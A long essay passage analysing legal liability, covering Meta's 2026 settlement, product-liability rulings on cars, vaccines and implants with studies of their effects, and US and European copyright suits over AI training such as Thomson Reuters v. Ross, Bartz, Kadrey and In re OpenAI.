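The settlement almost certainly caused the new limits, because a court can enforce them and Meta had not offered them before. But the company has a year to introduce them, according to Boston 25 News, and nobody yet knows whether they will improve children's health. An independent auditor will evaluate how well they work. The daily limits and compulsory pauses last five years unless rivals join, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Bipartisan Settlement with Meta* (2026).

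The causes of earlier changes are harder to identify. Snap removed its speed filter in June 2021, about six weeks after the Ninth Circuit's ruling. It had already disabled the filter at driving speeds and said that few people used it, so the ruling probably hastened the removal of a feature Snap had little reason to keep. In September 2024 Meta introduced Instagram Teen Accounts, with stricter privacy settings, limits on messages and a sleep mode. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, who was suing Meta, credited pressure from law enforcement, parents, teachers and health professionals, but called the changes "not nearly enough" (Legal Newsline's *Attorney General criticizes new Instagram teen accounts amid ongoing litigation* (2024)). Tong had an interest in giving lawsuits some of the credit. The US Senate had also passed a children's online safety bill by 91 votes to 3 seven weeks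 before the launch, and either the lawsuits or the bill could have been enough to prompt Meta's changes.

The litigation may also have discouraged companies from studying their products. In Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project. The plaintiffs obtained the documents in discovery, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that they presented them as proof that Meta had hidden what it knew. Meta said the study's method was flawed. Whoever is right, a company lawyer reading those filings could conclude that it is safer to avoid such research.

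Negligence law reduces this danger because a company is liable for risks it knew or should have known about. A company that skips research can therefore still lose, and doing so does not lower the compensation it owes. But a California jury can award punitive damages only if the company acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which is much easier to prove with an internal report. Punitive damages were half of the award in Kaley's case. A rule that gave companies some credit for investigating a risk and acting on it, as the Digital Services Act does for voluntary moderation, would remove part of the legal risk of doing research. No such rule applied in the 2026 trials.

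## Cars, vaccines and implants: rulings that made manufacturers pay for injuries

The parents who sued Snap over its speed filter relied on a manufacturer's duty to make a reasonably safe product. A century earlier, an American injured by an unsafe product could usually sue only the company that had sold it to them. Someone who bought a car from a dealer normally had no claim against the manufacturer, because they had no contract with it.

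### MacPherson and the wooden wheel

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick at eight miles an hour when a wooden wheel collapsed and the car threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company. There was evidence that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defective wood, and Buick had not made one. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer.

In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), New York's highest court ruled for MacPherson. Judge Benjamin Cardozo noted that the dealer who bought the car from Buick was the one person almost certain not to use it. New York courts had already let people outside the contract sue over a mislabelled poison, a badly built scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. From these cases Cardozo drew a general rule that a maker must take care if its product is reasonably certain to endanger people when carelessly made, and if it knows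 that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it. He left open whether the supplier of a component, such as the wheel, owed the same duty.

The dissenting judge noted that the wheel company had already supplied Buick with 80,000 wheels, none of which had proved to be made of defective wood. If one wheel in 80,000 failed and caused $8,000 of injuries, the expected harm would be 10 cents a wheel, and an inspection that caught the fault would be worthwhile if it cost less than that. Before the ruling, Buick would have paid for the inspection and avoided almost no liability, so it had a financial reason to skip even a cheap one. The ruling bound only New York's courts, but other states adopted the rule over the following decades.

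### Greenman and strict liability

MacPherson still had to prove that Buick had been careless. William Greenman's case removed that requirement in California. His wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later a piece of wood flew out of the lathe and hit him on the forehead. Experts testified that the screws holding the machine together were inadequate and that better fastenings would have prevented the accident. A jury awarded him $65,000.

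In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), the manufacturer objected that Greenman had not notified it as promptly as the law of sales required. Justice Roger Traynor replied that rules written for merchants should not decide the rights of injured consumers. He held that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the product injures someone. Traynor wrote that the purpose was to place the cost of injuries on manufacturers instead of on people "who are powerless to protect themselves". A year later, in a case against Ford, the Supreme Court of California applied the rule to a finished car, regardless of where the defect came from. Most other states soon adopted some form of strict liability.

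### Whether the rulings made cars safer

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, and the first federal standards for new cars took effect in 1968. Also in 1968, in *Larsen v. General Motors*, a federal appeals court held that carmakers must design cars to protect people in a crash as well as to avoid causing one. Courts had previously disagreed about this. Carmakers therefore faced a serious threat of liability for a car's overall design at about the same time as federal regulation, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

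The national death rate is weak evidence of the Act's effect. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and 1.1 in 2012, or by roughly 3 per cent a year both before and after the Act. The rate had been rising for five years before 1966, so the Act may have helped restore the earlier decline, but better roads, emergency medicine and campaigns against drunk driving also contributed.

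Studies of individual safety features provide better evidence. By comparing crashes in cars with and without each feature, the federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that these features had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960, more than half through seat belts. The estimate includes features that some carmakers installed before the rules required them. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers in safer cars took more risks, which cancelled out the benefit, but most later studies found a much smaller effect.

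No comparable estimate exists for liability. John Graham, a policy scholar, reviewed several car safety improvements for a 1991 book on liability and found little evidence that the threat of lawsuits had been necessary for them, though it may have brought some forward. Lawsuits can also cover dangers that regulators have not yet addressed. According to Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019), the agency took more than a decade to set standards for conventional cars. But federal rules can block suits. In 2000 the Supreme Court barred a claim that Honda should have fitted an airbag, because the regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.

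### Reyes and the warning that nobody passed on

Vaccine makers had fewer ways to respond to lawsuits than car companies, which could build better cars. The oral polio vaccine contained weakened live virus, which very rarely regained its strength and caused the disease. Even so, vaccination had helped reduce reported polio cases in the United States from 57,879 in 1952 to 33 in 1970.

One of those 33 was Anita Reyes, an eight-month-old who became paralysed from the waist down about two weeks after a nurse gave her the vaccine at a county clinic in Texas. Wyeth Laboratories had put a warning in the package. The nurse had read it, but the clinic's nurses did not normally pass such warnings on to parents. Wyeth's experts thought Anita had probably caught the ordinary virus, which was circulating in the county. The jury disagreed and awarded her family $200,000.

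In *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. Judge John Minor Wisdom accepted that the vaccine was worth selling even though nobody could make it completely safe, and that a drug maker normally has to warn only the doctor, who weighs the risks for each patient. But no doctor had weighed the risks for Anita, and Wyeth should have known that many clinics gave the vaccine to anyone who came. Wyeth therefore had to warn parents itself or make sure that someone else did. Wisdom also presumed that Anita's parents would have heeded a warning, unless Wyeth could show otherwise.

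This last step is the weakest, because most parents in a county with a polio outbreak would sensibly have accepted the vaccine's tiny risk if warned of it. The court's best evidence that a warning could have helped was that some local paediatricians had begun giving infants a killed-virus vaccine first, which built up protection before the live dose.

Warning recipients was cheap. In a later case, *Mazur v. Merck & Co*, an appeals court held that a vaccine maker had met its duty to warn by contracting with the federal Centers for Disease Control to do it. *Reyes* immediately increased manufacturers' liability for past conduct. In one suit against Lederle Laboratories, a jury had found for the company, but the trial judge ordered a second trial because of *Reyes*, and Lederle lost it, according to Judge Thornberry's opinion on the appeal. In 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a swine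 flu vaccine, so Congress made the federal government the defendant instead. The government eventually paid roughly $90 million.

### The whooping cough suits and the 1986 Act

The vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough (DTP) often caused fever and pain, and some parents believed that it also caused permanent brain damage. Families filed nine suits against its makers between 1978 and 1981, and more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s, according to the Supreme Court's account in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Two of the three American manufacturers stopped selling the vaccine. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual DTP sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine. A dose cost well under a dollar at the start of the 1980s. By 1986 Lederle charged $11.40 and set aside $8 of that for liability.

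The vaccine was probably not to blame in many of these cases. In 2006 the neurologist Samuel Berkovic and colleagues tested 14 patients whose brain damage had been attributed to whooping cough vaccination and found that 11 had mutations in a gene linked to severe childhood epilepsy. Making a safer product cannot reduce a company's liability for an illness that the product did not cause.

A vaccine maker is also unusually likely to leave the market because it earns only a small part of its product's benefit. Suppose a dose costs $1 to make, sells for $3, prevents $100 of illness and leads to $5 of injury claims. Society gains $94 from each dose, but the company loses $3. The company can raise the price, as Lederle did, but this is difficult when nobody can predict the claims and insurers will not cover them. In a 1985 magazine article, now in the Cato Institute's online archive, a critic of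 *Reyes* accused judges of threatening public health to give "a needed windfall" to a few suffering plaintiffs.

Parents and manufacturers both pressed for a new law. Parents wanted compensation and safer vaccines, and manufacturers wanted no liability, according to *Who is Responsible When A Vaccine Causes Injury?* by ACSH, an advocacy group that generally supports vaccination. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave each side part of what it wanted. Families apply first to a federal compensation programme and do not have to prove that anyone was at fault. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Payments for pain and suffering and payments for a death are each limited to $250,000, but payments for medical costs have no such limit. The programme has paid more than $5 billion since 1988.

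The Act also reversed the main holding of *Reyes*. Manufacturers no longer have to warn families directly, and doctors and clinics must instead hand out government-written information sheets. Families can still reject the programme's decision and sue, but in *Bruesewitz* the Supreme Court held that they cannot claim the vaccine should have had a safer design.

A tax on each dose pays for the programme. The rate was originally $4.56 for DTP and 6 cents for a version without the whooping cough component, reflecting the expected cost of injuries. It is now 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. Neither rate is lower for a company whose product is safer than a rival's. The Act restored supply mostly by removing the safety incentive that came from liability, leaving safety to regulators, reputation and public research. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made a similar objection in her dissent in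 *Bruesewitz*.

Vaccine innovation continued. Japan had introduced a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects in 1981, and American infants began to receive one in the 1990s, though its protection fades sooner. In a study that Galasso and Luo cite, the economist Amy Finkelstein found that three vaccine policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in clinical trials of new vaccines. One was the 1986 Act, but the other two raised demand, so the increase cannot be attributed to the liability shield alone.

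### Five cents' worth of polymer

Cardozo had left open whether component makers should also be liable. That question became urgent for medical implants in June 1990, when Vitek, the leading American maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Vitek's product in 1983, and surgeons liked the joints until they began to break up inside patients and damage the surrounding bone. With Vitek bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer.

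Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and DuPont's total revenue from it was a few thousand dollars. A total of 1,605 patients and spouses filed 651 lawsuits. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it more than $40 million, or about $25,000 per claimant. Meanwhile, women with silicone breast implants were suing the companies that supplied the silicone.

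Existing court rules protecting suppliers of raw materials helped DuPont win, but it still had to pay to prove its case again and again. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Implants accounted for only 0.005 per cent of polymer revenue, so suppliers gave up almost nothing by refusing the business. Makers of heart valves and pacemakers also lost suppliers, though their products had nothing to do with the failed jaw joints.

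Galasso and Luo measured the effect on new implants with a difference-in-differences study of American medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They sorted 46,645 patents into about 2,700 narrow technical categories and counted a category as implant technology if at least 80 per cent of its patents concerned implants. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had themselves failed, so that the results would show the effect on other implants.

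From 1990 on, implant categories averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than would be expected without the lawsuits, a shortfall of 36 per cent. The expected figure, about 1.54 a year, assumes that they would have stayed 0.52 below other device categories, as they were on average before 1990. Those other categories averaged 2.06 patents a year from 1990 on. The shortfall began in 1990 and widened as more suppliers left. Applications to the FDA for new high-risk implants also fell, by an estimated 50 per cent, though that figure is less precise.

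Two findings by Galasso and Luo suggest that the loss of suppliers was an important cause of the fall in implant patents, and that patients' fear of implants or implant makers' fear of being sued was not the whole explanation. The number of implant operations in American hospitals did not fall significantly compared with other operations. American companies' implant patents also fell more than those of foreign companies, which faced the same American patients and courts but could more easily buy materials abroad. DuPont's own research on polymers did not decline, because its other customers mattered far more to it than implant makers did.

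Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It protects companies that only supply raw materials or components for implants and lets them leave lawsuits early, provided that what they supplied is not defective. In the next 18 years, suppliers relied on the Act in five cases and won all five. American implant patenting returned to its earlier level, relative to other devices, within four or five years. That timing is consistent with the Act causing the recovery, but implant makers had also found substitute materials and offered suppliers better insurance.

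Galasso and Luo estimate the value of the missing devices at $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year. This figure is rough and does not fully count the injuries avoided because some bad implants never reached the market.

### Moderate and extreme liability

In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared large American companies' spending on liability insurance and on research in the 1980s. At low and moderate liability costs, companies with higher costs spent more on research relative to their size. At the average cost in the sample, liability raised this ratio by 15 per cent. At very high costs, liability lowered the ratio. Liability affected research on products more than research on manufacturing processes, which makes sense if companies were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits.

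This comparison covered companies at only one point in time, so it cannot rule out that inventive companies sell riskier products and therefore need more insurance. A later study by Galasso and Luo partly avoids this problem by using changes in state law. When states reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, patenting of medical devices fell, probably because doctors had less reason to buy equipment that prevents mistakes.

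### Whether lawsuits reduce injuries

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) covers 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced 37 sets of mass lawsuits, containing 215,483 individual cases. Suits over a type of device usually lasted about seven years, and during that time the company being sued was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The drop was about half as large for rivals selling the same type of device. Applications in other product lines did not fall, and the affected ones recovered once the suits ended. Companies may have delayed new devices partly out of legal caution, because plaintiffs can sometimes use an improved design as evidence that the old one was defective.

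Devices that companies introduced during and after the lawsuits seemed safer. The FDA received fewer reports of problems with them, and a smaller share of those reports involved death or injury. But Galasso and Luo did not know how many patients used each device, so lower sales could explain part of the fall in reports. Doctors may also have avoided using these devices on their sickest patients.

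Publicity may account for some of the improvement that lawsuits seem to produce, because discovery can reveal problems with a product. In 2019 the FDA released 6 million reports of device problems that it had previously withheld. *Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Kao and Cunningham, 2026) found that innovation in the affected markets then fell by 17 per cent, but that the new devices were safer and of higher quality. These changes resemble the pattern during lawsuits, although no court had ordered anyone to pay.

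Some studies have linked less liability to fewer deaths. Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) estimated that state laws limiting injury suits prevented about 24,000 accidental deaths, excluding road deaths, between 1981 and 2000. They suggested that lower liability costs made medical care and safety products cheaper. The result depends on comparing states that may have differed in other ways, and most of those deaths were unrelated to defective products.

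Small aircraft are a cleaner test. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in 2012 that the accident risk of these planes then fell, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Cessna, which had stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits, then resumed production. Overall, the evidence that lawsuits make particular products safer is reasonable, but nobody has shown convincingly that they reduce injuries across the economy.

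### When companies improved the product and when they left

| Product | Sales | Cost of lawsuits | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper-7 contraceptive device | $11 million a year | $1.5 million in one year | Its maker withdrew it |
| DTP vaccine | Lederle's annual sales | Potential liability of 200 times those sales | Two of three makers left and the third raised its price |
| DuPont's polymer for jaw implants | A few thousand dollars in total | More than $40 million over ten years | DuPont refused to supply permanent implants |

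G. D. Searle, the maker of the Copper-7, spent that $1.5 million on four lawsuits and won them all, as Viscusi recounts. DuPont also won every trial. A company can therefore leave a market even when it keeps winning in court, if defending a product costs too much compared with what the product earns. Both companies would have benefited from a way to end weak cases early, which the 1998 Act later provided, but a higher standard of proof would not have helped them much.

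Liability worked best where the defendant could reduce the danger for much less than its revenue from the product. Buick could inspect wheels, and the maker of the Shopsmith could use better screws. Liability worked badly where the defendant could do little. DuPont did not design the jaw implant, and Lederle could not prevent illnesses that its vaccine had not caused. When a company has no further precaution to take, a larger award adds no incentive for safety, and the company can reduce its liability only by selling less.

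Philipson, Sun and Goldman argue that if the FDA already controls a product's safety, lawsuits may only raise its price. Their argument assumes that the FDA catches dangers, which it failed to do when it allowed Vitek's implant onto the market. A 2008 Supreme Court ruling blocks most state-law suits over the design of devices that passed the FDA's strictest review, but manufacturers can still be sued over devices that passed an easier one.

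Galasso and Luo suggest that artificial intelligence and robotics could repeat the implant makers' experience, because many small companies depend on a few large suppliers and could go bankrupt after an accident, leaving the supplier as the only defendant worth suing. The comparison is only partly right, because DuPont could not change what Vitek did with its polymer, whereas an AI developer can retrain its model, restrict its uses or cut off a careless customer. Making the developer pay would therefore give it more reason to prevent harm than DuPont had, though it might still refuse to supply the riskiest customers.

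## Training AI on copyrighted work

Many of the largest claims against AI developers concern what they do before they have a product to sell, whereas carmakers and vaccine makers paid for injuries that their products caused after the sale. To train a language model, a developer collects an enormous amount of text, has the model predict each next word, and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. This requires copying the text, much of which is under copyright. The *Cox* ruling on internet providers does not cover this copying, so the developer's main defence is fair use.

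By December 2026 one US appeals court had ruled on that defence, in a case about a legal search engine. Two California trial judges had ruled mostly in favour of companies that make chatbots, but for conflicting reasons, and the biggest case was awaiting a decision in New York. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counts eight new suits in that month.

### How Ross built its training set

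Ross Intelligence, the start-up that Thomson Reuters sued over Westlaw's headnotes, began with three computer science students at the University of Toronto. They wanted to let lawyers type a question in plain English and get the passages of court opinions that answered it. Nobody owns court opinions, and Ross had about ten million of them, but it also needed examples of good answers to train its program. Westlaw had these, because its editors write headnotes for the points of law in an opinion and link each one to the passage it summarises. Westlaw refused to license the headnotes to a competitor, according to the ABA Journal.

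Ross instead paid a company called LegalEase to write training memos. According to the Third Circuit's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), LegalEase and a subcontractor wrote about 25,000 memos. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. They used thousands of headnotes to write the questions, and the "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross then trained its program on the memos to recognize responsive passages. The pairing of questions with passages was probably more useful to Ross than the headnotes' wording, but the appeal was about the wording.

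Thomson Reuters claimed that Ross had copied 21,787 headnotes. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 whose text closely resembled a memo question and differed significantly from the court opinion. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared these with the memos and the opinions, and found that any reasonable juror would have to conclude Ross had copied 2,243 of them. He left the rest for trial, and the appeal covered only those 2,243. Ross had closed its service in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

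### An "ordinary copyright case"

Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the appeal "no more than an ordinary copyright case", though Ross had presented it as a decision about the future of AI in law. The court had to decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether the copying was fair use. Originality requires only minimal creativity, and the editors had to choose which point to summarise, which facts to include and how to phrase the headnote, in 800 characters where possible. The court did not decide whether a headnote that merely repeats a judge's exact words would be original enough, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did so.

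The court then weighed the four fair use factors, which *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses in turn. One factor is the purpose of the use. Westlaw's headnotes help lawyers find relevant law, and Ross copied them to build a product that does the same. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes. The court accepted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but called it "minimally transformative, at best".

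Ross relied on two groups of earlier cases. In 2015 the Second Circuit had excused Google for scanning millions of books, because its search tool helped people find books and did not replace reading them. But Ross advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw. Courts have also excused programmers for copying software when that was the only way to reach the parts that copyright does not cover. Ross could have written its questions from the free court opinions but used headnotes because it was quicker, and the court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying."

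The nature of the work slightly favoured Ross, because the headnotes were published and largely factual. On the amount taken, Ross said it had used only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, about the share that all 21,787 disputed headnotes make up. The Third Circuit instead asked whether Ross had taken more than it needed, and treated each headnote as a complete work. Frankfurt Kurnit reported that Bibas had decided this factor for Ross in 2025 because Ross did not pass the headnotes on to the public. The Third Circuit's approach is worse for AI developers, who usually copy whole works but do not release the copies.

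Finally, the court found that Ross had harmed Thomson Reuters' market, since Ross meant to replace Westlaw and some law firms had switched. It also considered the market for training data. Thomson Reuters was already using the headnotes to train its own AI products, and the court wrote that "the market for licensing headnotes as text to train AI is rapidly developing". *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) goes too far in concluding from this that training is never fair once such a market is emerging, because the court weighed the lost licences together with direct competition and a barely transformative purpose.

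The opinion says that Ross's program was not generative AI, meaning that it only returned passages from existing opinions. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, lists two more differences from the suits against OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta: headnotes are less creative than most of the works in those suits, and Ross competed more directly with the copyright owner. Chatbot companies can more easily argue that their use of a novel is transformative, because a chatbot has many purposes besides replacing that novel. But a novel gets stronger protection than a headnote, and a chatbot, unlike Ross's program, can write text that competes with novels.

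Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to reach more readers, concluded that the court did fair use a disservice and objected mainly to how it treated merger. Under the merger doctrine, copyright does not cover a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways, because owning the sentence would then mean owning the idea. A one-line summary of a legal rule may well be such a sentence. The objection is reasonable for the simplest headnotes. It is weaker for the 2,243 headnotes, because their wording differed markedly from the judges', so there was clearly more than one way to state the point.

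Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, drew the opposite conclusion in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). The part of the court's reasoning most likely to apply to chatbots is its treatment of training as only a step towards the final product. A judge who follows it will ask what the finished chatbot is for and give less weight to AI companies' favourite argument, that models only analyse text.

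In April 2026 the same court held that UpCodes, a searchable database of building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards that it republished word for word. The standards were part of the law, and their owner had not proved that it lost sales. Ross relied on that ruling, but Sterne Kessler pointed out after the hearing that Thomson Reuters had better evidence of harm.

### Bartz and the pirated library

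Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, downloaded more than seven million pirated books from online libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued on behalf of others in the same position.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use, calling it "exceedingly transformative". The plaintiffs, who were authors, did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books. Alsup compared their fear of competition from AI-written books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. He also ruled that scanning books Anthropic had bought was fair use, because each digital file replaced a paper copy. But keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use, and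 buying a copy later did not excuse it.

Alsup then let the owners of the pirated books sue together as a class, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to Mills. It covers about 480,000 titles, at roughly $3,100 each. The number of titles is far below seven million because many of the files were duplicates and many other books lacked a timely copyright registration.

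The ruling gives AI developers a strong financial reason to buy books. If a used book costs $30 to buy and scan, a developer saves $3,070 by buying it instead of pirating it and paying the settlement rate. Buying is cheaper for any company that thinks it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of having to pay that rate. But authors earn nothing from used-book sales, so they gain little from future compliance.

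### Kadrey and market dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in the same San Francisco courthouse. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that he did so only because the authors had "made the wrong arguments", and that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

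Chhabria considered three ways in which training could harm an author's market:

- **Copied output.** If a model reproduces a book, people may read the output and not buy the book. Experts could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of the authors' books.
- **Lost licences.** If training required permission, authors could charge for it. Chhabria rejected this as circular, because an owner can always claim to have lost the fee for the use in dispute.
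- **Dilution.** A model can turn out so many novels, songs or articles that human authors sell fewer of their own, even if no output copies anything. Chhabria thought this argument could win many cases, but the authors had barely made it and offered no evidence.

If readers buy a million romance novels a year from 10,000 authors, each author sells an average of 100. If AI-written novels that copy none of those authors' books take a tenth of the sales, the average falls to 90. A court that counts only copied output as harm would find none, while a court that accepts market dilution would find a 10 per cent loss.

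Alsup answered that novelists all learn from other people's novels, and that copyright does not protect authors from competition by original works. Chhabria objected that a person who learns to write cannot flood a market, whereas one model can do so at almost no cost. The US Copyright Office had also accepted this kind of market dilution as a possible harm in a May 2025 report.

Showing that the copying caused the dilution is much harder. Removing one author's books from the training data would not noticeably change the number of AI novels. Courts partly deal with this by asking what would happen if everybody copied in the same way. But if a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could flood the market just as well, the harm comes from the technology rather than the copying, and an author would lose the same sales even if developers obeyed the law. Nobody has tested this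 at the scale of the leading models.

The Third Circuit did not need dilution to rule against Ross, though writers' groups had urged the theory on the court in a brief from the AI Coalition for Data Integrity. But its treatment of lost licences conflicts with Chhabria's. The Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the New York judge in the OpenAI case, also counts lost licence fees. In a 1994 case about scientists who photocopied journal articles for the oil company Texaco, it held that such fees matter if the market for licences is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Each licence that a developer buys helps to prove that a market exists, so a company that relies on fair use has some reason not to buy any.

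Judges also disagree about how much weight market harm should get. Matthew Sag, a law professor, criticised Bibas's decision in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) for calling market effect the single most important fair use factor, since the Supreme Court no longer ranks the factors that way.

### Germany, Britain and the European Union

European courts have concentrated on whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a suit by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs in response to simple prompts, so the court held that the model's weights contained copies of them, and that the European exception for text and data mining did not permit those copies. A week earlier, however, the High Court in London had held that the weights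 of Stability AI's image generator were not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs because they did not store them. Getty had dropped its claim over training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, and it won only a narrow trade mark claim. The EU's highest court is considering a case against Google over Gemini, brought by the Hungarian publisher Like Company. In November 2026 an adviser to the court said that Gemini may infringe when it reproduces recognisable parts of articles or gets around paywalls, according to Slashdot's *EU Court Advisor Warns Google AI Chatbot May Breach Copyright Rules* (2026). The court often follows its advisers but does not have to.

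### In re OpenAI

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The *Times* said the companies had copied millions of its articles and that ChatGPT could repeat some of them almost word for word. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, under the name *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*.

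*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that both sides asked Stein for summary judgment in September 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works without reproducing them. The authors and publishers reply that the companies made unlicensed copies, some from pirate sites, and built products that compete with the originals.

On 4 September the US Justice Department filed a statement supporting OpenAI's side, urging Stein to hold that training AI on copyrighted work is fair use. Judges do not have to follow such statements. Ross brought the statement to the Third Circuit's attention but lost before the end of the month. Thomson Reuters had answered that the statement did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

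On 6 November Stein accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 52 by the October deadline: 26 for the authors and publishers, 18 for OpenAI and Microsoft, and eight neutral. The film-maker Ken Burns and the economist Joseph Stiglitz joined briefs for the plaintiffs. The defendants' supporters include the Electronic Frontier Foundation, library associations, the image generator Midjourney and the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI.

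In its brief, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that markets for training licences already exist and that Stein should not follow *Bartz* or *Kadrey*. The brief relies heavily on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that licensing a Warhol portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine was not fair use when it served the same purpose as the photograph the portrait was based on. The Computer and Communications Industry Association replies that developers copy works to analyse them, not to read or distribute them, which makes training one of the clearest examples of a transformative use.

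The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a middle position, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). It thinks that training was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT probably infringes when it fetches a web page and reproduces it in an answer. This distinction seems the most natural basis for a compromise, because an answer that repeats this morning's news can replace a visit to the newspaper's site regardless of how OpenAI trained the model.

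The plaintiffs lost some of their evidence of dilution in October, when Stein struck out a study that suggested AI books were displacing human ones. OpenAI said that the study's author had not disclosed a conflict of interest over funding. The author denies this, but the plaintiffs did not oppose OpenAI's request to strike it. The loss could matter because *Kadrey* failed for lack of evidence.

The last scheduled briefs were due on 6 November, and oral argument comes next. Stein could rule for one side, rule differently for books and news, or decide that a jury must settle some of the facts. The losing side would almost certainly appeal to the Second Circuit, so a binding answer is probably more than a year away.

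### Between $8 billion and $324 billion

Publishers in the case are suing over 10.8 million works, according to Rijo. At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion. They would total $324 billion at the normal maximum of $30,000 per work, and $1.62 trillion at the $150,000 maximum for wilful infringement. At the *Bartz* rate of $3,100, they would total $33.5 billion.

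The real figure would almost certainly be different, for several reasons:

- **Registration.** An owner can normally claim statutory damages only for works registered before the infringement began, or within three months of publication. This rule was one reason for the small number of titles in *Bartz*.
- **What counts as one work.** The law treats all the parts of a compilation as a single work, and the Second Circuit has applied this to songs on an album. If a judge treated a newspaper issue with 150 articles in the same way, 10.8 million articles would become 72,000 works, and the range would fall to between $54 million and $2.2 billion. Publishers can answer that they also publish each article separately online.
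- **Partial wins.** If only the pirated copies or the copied outputs infringe, most of the 10.8 million works may drop out.
- **The value of the works.** A judge or jury picks the sum within the range, and a short news report is worth less than a novel. A court can also reduce an award that is wildly out of proportion to the harm.
- **Settlement.** Anthropic paid about four times the statutory minimum for the titles in its settlement, and about 2 per cent of the wilful maximum.

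The *Times* also asked in its complaint for the destruction of every model that incorporates its work, which may be a bigger threat to OpenAI than damages. A court has to consider the public interest before ordering this, and ChatGPT's many lawful uses make such an order unlikely. But the possibility improves the publishers' position in settlement talks, much as the threat of an injunction does in patent cases.

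### What developers would do next

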